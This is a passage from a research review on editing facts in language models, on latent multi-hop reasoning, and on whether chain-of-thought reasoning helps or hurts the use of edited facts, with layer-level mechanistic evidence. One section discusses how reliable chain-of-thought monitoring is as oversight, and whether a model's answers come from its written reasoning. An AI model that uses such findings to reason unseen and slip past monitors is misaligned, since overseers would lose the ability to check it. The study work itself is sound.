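Chance-level accuracy can hide partial knowledge, for example if the right city is regularly the model's second choice. The researchers therefore measured the two open-weight models' loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. Throughout training, the loss was nearly the same for the right cities as for cities randomly shuffled among the questions. To ensure that these two models answered directly, the researchers allowed only valid answers as output and rejected any reply that contained the spouse's name.

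This design removes most other reasons a model might give the new answer only after reasoning. Russ doesn't exist, so no old fact competes with the new one, and the training worked, since the model can state both facts. The remaining explanation is that these models could combine the two facts only by writing one of them down.

Llama's success at combining the two facts in writing depended partly on the worked chains of thought in its training data. When the researchers left these out, the model could still recall both facts but was much worse at combining them.

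The researchers then tried to repair the direct answers, which may have failed because of the order in which the network stores the facts. A hidden state passes through the layers once, so the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that holds the spouse's birthplace. They trained Llama on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and on the two-hop questions while updating every layer. They ran the sequence twice so that later stages wouldn't erase earlier ones. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Storage order couldn't fully explain the failure anyway, because if facts settled in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and the model should have answered about half the questions.

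The other attempt targeted the intermediate step. Ordinary training rewards a correct final answer however the model arrives at it, so the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the text, and $c$ sets the weight of the new term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is low when the hidden state after block 10, at the last token of the words that describe the spouse, represents that spouse. In one version, the hidden state had to predict the spouse's name when the researchers passed it straight to the network's output stage. In the other, it had to resemble the network's input vector for that name. Llama learned to represent the spouse this way for the couples in its two-hop training questions but not for other couples, and its direct answers remained at chance. The extra term doesn't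 reward the model for using the spouse to find the birthplace, so a richer version might still work.

### When direct answers do work

Llama's direct answers improved when the two facts appeared together. In one experiment, the researchers put both facts in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace. In another, they skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt in random order, along with the facts about ten other couples. In both cases, Llama answered some two-hop questions directly.

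The result with shared documents is weaker evidence than it looks. If "Russ" and "Showing" always occur in the same document, the model can learn to associate them without using Hay, a possibility that Balesni and colleagues raise. Accuracy also depended on the text between the two facts. Details about the same couple made little difference, facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall anything from its weights because it can attend to both facts directly.

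The most useful experiment for anyone who edits facts joins an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language or when it came out. They built 17 sets of about 20 facts like this. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right when it answered directly. It can't have memorised those answers, because each one depends on an invented fact. By a rough calculation, it could recall both facts for about 64% of the questions, and it combined them in just under a third of those.

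A typical knowledge edit also pairs a new fact with one the model already knows. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, its location is new to the model, but the model already knows that Paris is in France. Other tests edit both facts. In MQuAKE's full counterfactual set, 2,454 two-hop questions involve one edited fact and 2,425 involve two. An average over all of them therefore mixes a task that Llama could sometimes do without writing out the steps with one that it may be unable to do without them.

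Balesni and colleagues have no firm explanation for why one real fact makes such a difference. In preliminary experiments, differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing did not account for it. They suspect the network represents the bridge entity differently as the result of one lookup than as the starting point of the next.

They warn other researchers about two kinds of misleading result. A *spurious success* is a correct direct answer that the model memorised or reached by a shortcut. A *spurious failure* occurs because the experiment is too unlike the way developers train large models. If they had stopped after Russ and Hay, they might have concluded that language models cannot combine facts without writing, which would make reading a chain of thought a very reliable form of oversight. The Scala experiment contradicts that conclusion. They recommend testing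 whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour by giving models whole tasks to carry out while another model reads their reasoning.

### Edits that a chain of thought does not rescue

Writing out the reasoning helps only if the edited model can recall the new fact as it writes and still reason coherently. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Propagation and Pitfalls* with 5,037 questions that require operations such as counting, sorting or comparing. One question is how many more provinces Mexico has than Canada. They measured how often a correct original answer changed to the intended new one.

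For a 7-billion-parameter model with the new facts in its prompt, this happened 25% of the time when it answered directly and 31% of the time after a chain of thought. After fine-tuning, the rates were 8% and 14%. With MEMIT, the rate fell from 9% for direct answers to 3% after a chain of thought.

The researchers also checked whether the facts in each chain of thought supported its final answer. They did so in 87% of chains before editing, 81% after fine-tuning, and only 15% after MEMIT. Many of the MEMIT chains would count as within-run mismatches. But the edits had probably damaged the model so badly that it wrote nonsense, so these mismatches are weak evidence that its answers come from somewhere other than its reasoning. Many facts in this benchmark also don't fit the simple triples that MEMIT requires.

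General damage poorly explains the results that Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) report in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They edited Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with realistic changes, such as a fictional new chief executive for a real company. They tested ROME and MEMIT, as well as AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same family that changes the weights only in directions that should leave a sample of other knowledge undisturbed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

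| Method | Edited fact, direct | Edited fact, CoT | Multi-hop, direct | Multi-hop, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 100 | 96.5 | 86.5 | 83.5 |

When a model edited with any of the three weight editors reasons, it loses the edited fact before it can combine it with others. These models could still reason in writing, since they answered 84–92% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly when they did so. Part of the loss comes from the model using its own wording when it reasons, since ROME's edits held for only 38% of paraphrased questions even in direct answers. But MEMIT's edits held for 62% of those questions, and its score after reasoning was still below 10%.

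After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B used the new facts in 86.5% of multi-hop questions without writing anything. It can therefore use a plausible new fact in its latent computation, even though an 8-billion-parameter model could not combine Russ and Hay that way. Implausible facts were harder to use. After the same kind of fine-tuning on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, the score was only 24% for direct answers and 27% for answers after reasoning.

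Gao and colleagues' method starts with a short background story about each change. The unedited model makes up multi-hop questions that depend on the new fact and answers them with the story in its prompt. They then train a copy of the model, which usually doesn't see the story, to respond the same way. They train one version on the final answers alone and another on the reasoning as well.

The answer-only version answered about 94% of the multi-hop questions on the realistic changes correctly, with or without a chain of thought. On a subset that needs two or three new facts at once, it scored 71.9% without a chain of thought and 99.0% with one. This is the study's clearest case of a model combining new facts better in writing. But the subset seems to be small, because every published score on it is a multiple of 1/96 to within rounding, which would fit 32 questions in each of three runs.

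Even 71.9% is far from chance. Practice on multi-hop questions can't fully explain this result, because a version trained only on direct questions about each fact scored 62.5%. Size may matter, since Qwen3-32B is larger than the open-weight models that failed on Russ and Hay. The bridge entity may matter too. These changes concern officials, chief executives and headquarters, so the two facts in a question may often be linked by a country or company that the model already knew well. Scala was also a familiar bridge, but Hay wasn't. An experiment that varied only the familiarity of the bridge entity could test this.

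On the counterfactual edits, the same answer-only training had the opposite result. The model got 89.0% correct when answering directly and 43.6% after a chain of thought. In one trace, it produced the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional and reverted to the information it had before the edit. Training on the reasoning as well raised the score after a chain of thought to 83.0%. With the same training method, then, answering after a chain of thought can score 27 points higher than answering directly on one set of facts and 45 points lower on another.

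### An edit that depends on the written words

With some editors, it is easy to see why a chain of thought would help. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, almost half of them in a lookup table. At each position in the text, the network looks up stored vectors for the last two, three and four tokens and blends them into its input. EngramEdit changes only what the model receives from this table.

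After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, the model preferred the new answer for 99.5% of the edited statements and 97.0% of their paraphrases. In a separate test, the researchers applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases, 100 cases at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases the model got right with EngramEdit and with four of the other editors they tested. AdaLoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the existing weights. MoEEdit adapts the approach of ROME and MEMIT to networks that send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts.

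| Method | Two hops, direct | Two hops, CoT | Three hops, direct | Three hops, CoT | Four hops, direct | Four hops, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit | 9.5 | 36.9 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| MoEEdit | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

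With EngramEdit, reasoning almost quadrupled accuracy on two-hop questions. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit was little better than plain fine-tuning, and on four-hop questions it was worse. With three of the editors in the table, reasoning lowered accuracy at every number of hops. The model, questions and prompts were the same throughout, so whether written reasoning helps depends heavily on the editing method.

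One MQuAKE case shows why EngramEdit might need the model to write out its reasoning. The edits make Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. The model must name the head of state of Santos's country, from a question that contains his name but not "United Kingdom". If the model answers at once, nothing in the text triggers a lookup of the vectors that carry the second edit, but the lookup can happen if the model first writes "United Kingdom" in its reasoning.

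Cai and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and one of their experiments supports it for single facts. Switching off the edited vectors for a fact made the model favour the original answer again, while switching off an equal number of other edited vectors made no difference. For multi-hop reasoning, the explanation is still a plausible inference. If it's right, writing the bridge entity is part of how this model reaches the new answer.

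The size of the effect is harder to judge. The model had at most 128 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, which is tight for a four-hop question. The breakdown by number of hops also leaves out the unedited model, so it can't show how much of the 27-point gain on two-hop questions would have come from reasoning without any edit.

### How well current models do without writing

Small, unedited models struggle with multi-hop questions even when the prompt contains every fact they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of text. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of three more people to one of the first three by birth year. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone from the second group.

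When the prompt stated the year directly, every model trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99%. When the answer took two steps, nearly all the models scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All these models were only pretrained. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is about the same size as those transformers but had far more training, answered some two-hop questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt.

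Frontier models are much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports results on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon to answer this. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. The best current models can probably do more, since GPT-6 Astra can do fairly long tasks without a chain of thought.

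Shortcuts can inflate scores like these. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it answers correctly without recalling the year. The researchers therefore leave out questions whose first item and answer may have appeared together in training. Few texts are likely to mention both Tesla and radon, so a model is less likely to use this shortcut on the question about Tesla's age.

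When an 8-billion-parameter model fails to use an edited fact in a direct two-hop answer, the edit may not be the main reason, because models of that size often fail with unedited facts too. Testing a frontier model is more informative. If it directly answers most two-hop questions about unedited facts that are just as hard to recall, but needs a chain of thought for the edited ones, the edit is probably the cause.

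## Where an edited fact gets lost inside the network

Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model gives Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still gives Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, use this example to argue that a model looks up the same fact in different layers depending on whether the question names the fact's subject. If so, an edit can change the result of one lookup but not the other.

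### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Take the prompt "The capital of the country where Barcelona is located is". The usual account of how a model answers it directly has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the network looks up Barcelona's country. By the end of the phrase "the country where Barcelona is located", the hidden state represents Spain.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, along with the fact that the question is about a capital.
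3. In later layers, the network looks up the capital of Spain at that last token, and "Madrid" becomes the most likely next word.

ROME, MEMIT and similar editors change MLPs in fairly early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Zhang and colleagues put such edits in layers 3 to 8. If a question contains the word "Spain", the word's hidden state picks up "Hartford" as it passes through those layers. The Barcelona question doesn't contain the word, and by the time the last token represents Spain, it has already passed the edited layers. The later layers then supply the old capital, because the edit didn't change them.

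The same edit can work in a different two-hop question that needs the edited fact first, such as "Who is the mayor of the capital of Spain?" The question contains "Spain", so the early layers return Hartford, and the later layers only have to look up Hartford's mayor.

A chain of thought should help with the Barcelona question. Once the model has written "Barcelona is in Spain. The capital of Spain is", the word "Spain" is in the text and passes through every layer from the first. The second hop is then a lookup of a single fact, the case the edit was designed for. If this account is right, a model edited only in its early layers could easily answer "Madrid" when asked directly and "Hartford" after reasoning.

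### Evidence that the bridge entity comes first

Researchers can read what a hidden state represents, but this shows only that the information is there. They can also change the state and see what happens to the answer, which can show that the model uses the information.

Zhang and colleagues read GPT-J's hidden states with the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer. At the last token of two-hop prompts, the bridge entity was most prominent in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the bridge entity, they saw no such early peak.

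They then altered the hidden state at the last token to suppress the bridge entity. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the probability of the final answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. GPT-J therefore uses the bridge entity in those layers.

Their claim that deeper MLPs perform the second lookup has weaker support. When they suppressed the bridge entity in the output of a single MLP, they found an effect in layers 17 to 21, and a similar test on LLaMA-2-7B gave a consistent result. However, they read the answer's probability from the output they had just altered rather than from the end of the network, so this doesn't show that the model's final answer depends on those MLPs.

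In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's representation of the bridge entity with that of another entity. For a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". Swaps like this worked 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Replacing the relation instead, for example "currency" with "capital", worked about 55% of the time in both. The entity swaps are strong evidence because the answer changed to the specific alternative the researchers had predicted, whereas damage to the network would usually just make its answers worse.

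Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for the attention heads involved, which are units in each layer that move information between tokens. In 100 cases on GPT-2 Large, they compared each prompt with a version about a different subject and measured how far individual heads could restore the original bridge entity or the original answer. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly restored the answer, though many heads restored both. The researchers tested the bridge entity with a one-fact question and the answer with the full two-hop question, so the difference between the heads may partly reflect the different prompts.

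### Moving the edit to another layer

If an early edit misses the second lookup, it should work much better when the edited fact comes first. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, using about 300 two-hop questions for each position. The edited model answered 64.3% correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before the edits, the model had answered 50.6% and 41.7% of the original questions correctly, so the second set was only somewhat harder.

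Editing a later layer should reverse this pattern. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J at four depths. They put eight short question-and-answer pairs in the prompt to encourage direct answers. The edited fact came first in 240 of the two-hop questions and second in 359. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to these questions and to reworded questions about the edited fact alone.

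| Edited layer | Edited fact first: fact alone | Edited fact first: two-hop | Edited fact second: fact alone | Edited fact second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

As the edit moved deeper, the model got worse at recalling the new fact but used it more often as the second hop. The researchers changed only the layer, so this is causal evidence that depth matters. The drop in recall probably has to do with ROME's key, the vector that stands for the subject. The keys for an original prompt and its rewording had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 but only 0.50 at layer 25, so a late edit is less likely to work when the prompt is reworded. Even at the best depth, the model answered only 10% of the second-hop questions correctly, so putting the edit in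 the right layer is evidently not enough.

Yao and colleagues compared ROME with WISE, which adds alternative weights to a late layer and uses them when the input resembles an edited fact. On Qwen 2.5, ROME scored 10.6% when the edited fact came first and 8.3% when it came second, while WISE scored 8.3% and 33.6%. Each method did better in the position that the layer account predicts. But that account doesn't explain why WISE scored 49.9% on first-hop edits on Llama 3, compared with ROME's 16.7%, since WISE's edits should come too late for the first lookup.

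He and colleagues put the new fact in several layers at once by computing separate ROME edits for layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 and installing all six in one model. Accuracy rose to 39.8% when the edited fact came second and fell to 23.3% when it came first. The average was 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for an edit at layer 5 alone. They attribute the gain partly to the model having more ways to chain the two facts.

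The six copies may also make the model produce the new object too readily. When the edited fact comes second, that object is the right answer, so the model can score well without chaining the facts. On a separate test of neighbouring facts, specificity fell from 76.3% with one edit to 17.0% with six. When the edited fact came first, the model often stopped at the new object, for example naming a building instead of its country. Excluding that intermediate answer raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 52 in the model with six edits, but only from 121 to 125 in the unedited model. So some of the apparent success on second-hop edits is probably overfitting.

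### Editing early and late layers together

Zhang and colleagues based their method, IFMET, on the layer account. It first edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with an ordinary prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 with a two-hop prompt that implies Spain, such as the one about Barcelona, and applies this edit at the prompt's last token.

On a subset of MQuAKE, IFMET answered 28.4% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 15.9% for PMET. Using the two-hop prompts on early layers gave 15.1%, and using one-hop prompts on later layers gave 17.7%. IFMET's extra prompts use the same kinds of relation as the benchmark, so some of its gain could come from exposure to similar questions. But using those prompts on early layers brought no gain, which supports the claim that the depth of the edit matters. IFMET also reduced specificity from 78.6% to 69.9%.

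The full results also cover the case where GPT-J wrote a chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions that got the new answer, grouped by whether the edits were near the start or the end of the chain of facts. The unedited model sometimes gives the new answer by coincidence.

| Method | Edit near start, direct | Edit near start, CoT | Edit near end, direct | Edit near end, CoT |
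|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| PMET | 12.1 | 19.8 | 6.5 | 11.9 |
| IFMET | 20.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 35.2 |

For edits near the end of the chain, PMET's direct answers were no better than the unedited model's, but with a chain of thought PMET was about 4 points ahead. After IFMET edited the later layers too, a chain of thought added less than 2 points on these questions. This roughly fits the idea that a chain of thought lets the model use an edit in the earlier layers that its direct answer misses.

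The improvement is small, though. After PMET, the model gave the old answer to 43% of these questions when it reasoned first and 42% when it answered directly. A chain of thought also helped more with edits near the start, where the account gives less reason to expect a benefit. These scores don't show whether GPT-J wrote the bridge entity correctly or which fact it recalled afterwards. The evidence that direct answers miss early edits is much stronger than the evidence that writing down the bridge entity solves the problem. Yao and colleagues also suggest that a chain of thought replaces a complicated lookup with simpler ones, but they did not test this.

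### When the second lookup fails

Yao and colleagues also examined failures with unedited facts, where a model knows, for example, that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is its capital, yet can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. They divided these failures into two groups by whether the model could use the second fact in at least one other two-hop question with the same bridge entity.

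Yao and colleagues then looked for the bridge entity at the last token in Llama 3. They found it in 68% of the questions the model answered correctly, 60% of the first group of failures and only 18% of the second. When it was present in the second group, it first appeared at layer 21 on average, compared with layer 13 for correct answers. They suspect that the signal in the first group is too weak to trigger the next lookup, and that in the second group it usually doesn't reach the last token.

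To test this, they copied hidden states from one place to another. Strengthening the information in place worked better for the first group, while copying it from the end of the first-hop phrase to the last token usually worked better for the second. These interventions show that the facts were available and that many failures could be repaired inside the network. The weak-signal explanation is more speculative.

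Their editing method, CaKE, trains the model on small tasks that require the new fact at different stages. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. In one task, this person wears green and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it has to identify the person before it can use the new fact. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and the model must give the page that mentions the person's country, so it has to use the new fact before it can find the page. CaKE trains small additional matrices in every layer.

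On one set of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% correctly after CaKE, compared with 27.6% after training similar matrices on the plain facts, 23.2% after the researchers' version of IFMET, and 17.6% after ROME. On Llama 3 70B, the gap between CaKE and training on plain facts was smaller, 65.4% against 53.2%. CaKE makes new facts easier to use, but better accuracy doesn't prove that it repaired the failures the researchers had identified. As evidence of that repair, they offer one example, a question about the baseball player Eddie Mathews, in which the bridge entity was more prominent at the last token after CaKE than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

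Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that changing MLPs alone is not enough. Their method, MCircKE, estimates which connections matter for a multi-hop question and trains only the parts of the network they join, including attention. In 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large, it scored 73.2% on single facts and 67.7% on multi-hop questions. Training only the MLPs gave 58.9% and 26.0%, while training everything gave 61.4% and 39.3%. This suggests that attention must also change for the model to use a new fact well. However, the comparison favours MCircKE because the researchers selected its components with multi-hop prompts built from the original facts in each case.

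They also used the logit lens to track the new bridge entity after edits to the first fact. In the final layer, its median rank among all possible next tokens improved from 1,072 to 34. This result is correlational, since they did not remove the new bridge entity to see whether the answer changed back.

### Does the new answer pass through the bridge entity?

An edit could also raise the probability of the final answer without changing the step before it. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. Their method edits "query" neurons, which they think represent the bridge entity, and the later "value" neurons that the query neurons activate. In a masking experiment on Qwen3-8B, they removed the value edits and kept the query edits, then gave the model a prompt about where Tim Duncan's sport originated.

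At the word "plays", the network still pointed to "basketball", and the MLPs' importance score stayed at 0.98 after rounding. At the final word, "from", the score fell from 0.95 to 0.56, and the leading words changed from "USA" and "America" to "country" and "many". The paper calls this definitive evidence that the edit passes through the bridge entity.

The experiment is weak evidence that a new fact passes through the bridge entity. It used a single prompt, and both answers are true, since Duncan played basketball and the sport began in the United States. An unedited model's hidden state would probably also point to "basketball" at the same word. A stronger test would change Duncan's sport with an edit, then check whether removing the new sport from the hidden state also removes the new country.

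In a more useful experiment, the researchers switched off 100 query neurons in layer 16 of GPT-J, which reduced its two-hop performance by 46%. Doing the same in layer 18 reduced it by 62%. Far fewer value neurons in layers 17 to 19 then became active. This is causal evidence that middle layers feed later lookups, but it provides little information about edits. The exact location of those lookups is less certain, because the paper also places value neurons in layers 29 and 30 of GPT-J, which has only 28 layers. ACE's accuracy scores can't establish how well the edits work in direct answers, because the researchers measured accuracy using chain-of-thought prompts.

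### What happens to the old fact

A successful edit doesn't necessarily remove the old fact. In March 2026, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B before and after edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and new facts in the prompt. They estimated how much each part of the network raised or lowered the log-probability of a word. For a component $c$ in layer $\ell$ and a word $y$, the change after the edit is

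$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{\ell,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{\ell,c}(y).$$

A positive value means that the component favours the word more than it did before. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the shift towards the new answer. In the middle layers, attention and MLPs both pushed the old answer down. Although ROME changes only an MLP, attention probably plays a large part because the edited MLP adds the new fact to the hidden state at the subject's name, and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt.

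The attribution scores are observational, so the researchers also intervened directly. Without changing the weights, they adjusted attention outputs and the hidden states these feed into, in the layers they had identified from the scores. This produced the new answer for 99% of the edits on a sample from CounterFact in both models, while adjusting only the MLPs brought limited gains. Changing the hidden states in those layers is therefore enough to change an answer, but this doesn't show that ROME or fine-tuning changes answers in the same way.

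If the network suppresses the old answer, the old fact may still be available when something weakens the suppression. He and colleagues found that after an edit, the original answer remained among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases. An analysis presented in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, examined cases, termed *superficial editing*, in which a model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but certain other prompts bring back the old one. The old answer can return only if the network still holds some of the original knowledge.

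### Several routes to one fact

These experiments make it likely that a model can reach the same fact by several partly separate routes. The best evidence comes from swapping bridge entities and editing at different depths, because both interventions changed the answers as the layer account predicted. The exact layers are less certain, and most of this work used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

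The routes overlap, since a late edit can also affect the answer to a question that names the subject, though an early edit works better there. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the early edit and changed only layers 16 to 20 with two-hop prompts, GPT-J still preferred the new answer for 66.6% of ordinary one-fact prompts, compared with 88.2% with PMET's early edit.

Some questions may also have a shortcut that doesn't use the bridge entity. Yao and colleagues selected questions that Llama 3 could answer even without the words that connect the first item to the bridge entity. When they edited the first fact, about 65% of the answers still changed to match the edit, so most of them evidently depended on that fact despite the apparent shortcut.

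The position of the edited fact therefore matters for a test of faithfulness. If a model answers "Hartford" when the question names Spain, "Madrid" when the question only implies it, and "Hartford" after a chain of thought that mentions Spain, the edit has probably missed the lookup that produced "Madrid". But the layer account can't explain the edits to Qwen3-32B that worked in direct answers and disappeared when the model reasoned, because that model could write the subject's name and still lose the new fact.

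## Old facts that return when the model reasons

AlphaEdit and similar methods made edits to Qwen3-32B that mostly disappeared when the model reasoned. The scores don't show how this happened, but the reasoning traces give some idea. In them, edited models sometimes state the new fact first and then reason to a different answer.

### Traces that drop the edit

Ren and colleagues looked for this in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one case they edited the model to give Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. Its trace opens with "Dagobert?", continues "Wait, no", and describes Eteocles as possibly a king of the Franks. It then suggests Clovis I as the father. After a line about double-checking, it repeats the claim in more confident terms and concludes that Dagobert was a later king.

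They published four such cases:

| Question | Edited answer | What happens in the trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father of Eteocles | Dagobert | The model moves Eteocles to the Frankish kingdom | Clovis I |
| Spouse of Atreus | Darius III | The model makes Atreus a Persian king, then doubts it | No verified spouse |
| Constellation of the star Tau Herculis | Hornax | The model turns Hornax into the name of the star | Hercules |
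| Child of Kanye West | William Walker Scranton | The model starts discussing a film role instead | A film character's name |

Ren and colleagues say that the model's reasoning often brings back outdated knowledge, but only one of these four traces ends with the true answer. In Greek myth, Eteocles is a son of Oedipus, but the trace never mentions Oedipus. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the edited name probably led the model to a more famous Frankish king. The true answer returns for Tau Herculis, but the star's name strongly hints at it.

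The model may not have learned many of the old facts, since it got most of the benchmark's unrelated questions wrong before any edits. A trace that abandons an edit can therefore end in a guess, so an experimenter should check that the unedited model could state the old fact before concluding that the fact returned.

The study's reliability scores give a rough idea of how often a trace loses the edit, which the study doesn't count directly. After single edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, gave the new answer 80% of the time with ROME and 83% with AlphaEdit. The reasoning model gave it 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. With MEND, the rate was higher on the reasoning model, at 36% compared with 18% on the chat model. The two models differ in more than whether they reason, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop with ROME and AlphaEdit the traces caused.

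*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, also tested this reasoning model with the new facts in its prompt. With IKE, which adds examples of how to use such facts, the model gave the new answer 94% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. With ICE, another prompting method, it did so 66% and 54% of the time.

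Prompting leaves the old facts in the weights, so their presence there is evidently not enough to make the model return to them when it reasons. The Eteocles trace also contained the word "Dagobert", but only as the model's own first guess, which it could retract, whereas a prompt presents the new fact as information from the user.

### What forced answers hide

Many studies of editing would have missed these failures because they score edits by *teacher forcing*. The experimenter doesn't let the model write an answer. Instead, the experimenter supplies the new answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. For a question $x$ and a new answer with tokens $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_m$, the score is

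$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_{y}\,p(y \mid x, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}) = y^*_i\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's most likely next token is correct and 0 otherwise. For every prediction after the first, the model is given the correct earlier tokens. If the new answer is "Brasenose College, Oxford", a model that would never have written "Brasenose" can still predict "College" after being given "Brasenose". The model also never writes a trace, so it can't produce reasoning that rejects the edit.

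Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, measured the consequences in models that answer questions about pictures. In their example, the picture shows the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit changes the institution to Brasenose College. The model scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but when it wrote freely, it identified the UNAM library in its trace, rejected the edit and answered UNAM.

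Their alternative measure, *Grounded Success*, counts an answer only if it matches the edit and a second language model judges that the trace bases the answer on the edited fact. On Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, scores under teacher forcing were 5.5 to 99 percentage points higher than under Grounded Success, depending on the editing method and the pictures. On LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write a trace, the difference was always below 23 points.

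Much of that difference comes from damaged output rather than from reasoning that contradicts the edits. After fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small added matrices) or WISE, Vision-R1 could not produce a properly formatted trace. The 99-point difference comes from WISE, after which 68% of Vision-R1's outputs were repetitive or garbled.

Rejection is easier to see with IKE, which does not change the model's weights. The researchers separated pictures compatible with the edit from pictures that contradict it, such as a film poster that reads "Apollo 13" when the edit says the film is *Primary Colors*. The table shows Grounded Success for questions asked with a different photograph of the same subject.

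| Model | IKE, compatible picture | IKE, contradicting picture | LoRA, compatible picture | LoRA, contradicting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% | 90.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% | 73.4% | 43.2% |

When a model rejects an edit, it typically describes the picture, states that the supplied fact contradicts it, and answers from the picture. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' ability to reason against an edit. Their results make this doubtful, since Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in reasoning mode and accepted the edits even less often than Vision-R1. More capable models may answer from the picture rather than from a false caption, whether or not they write out their reasoning.

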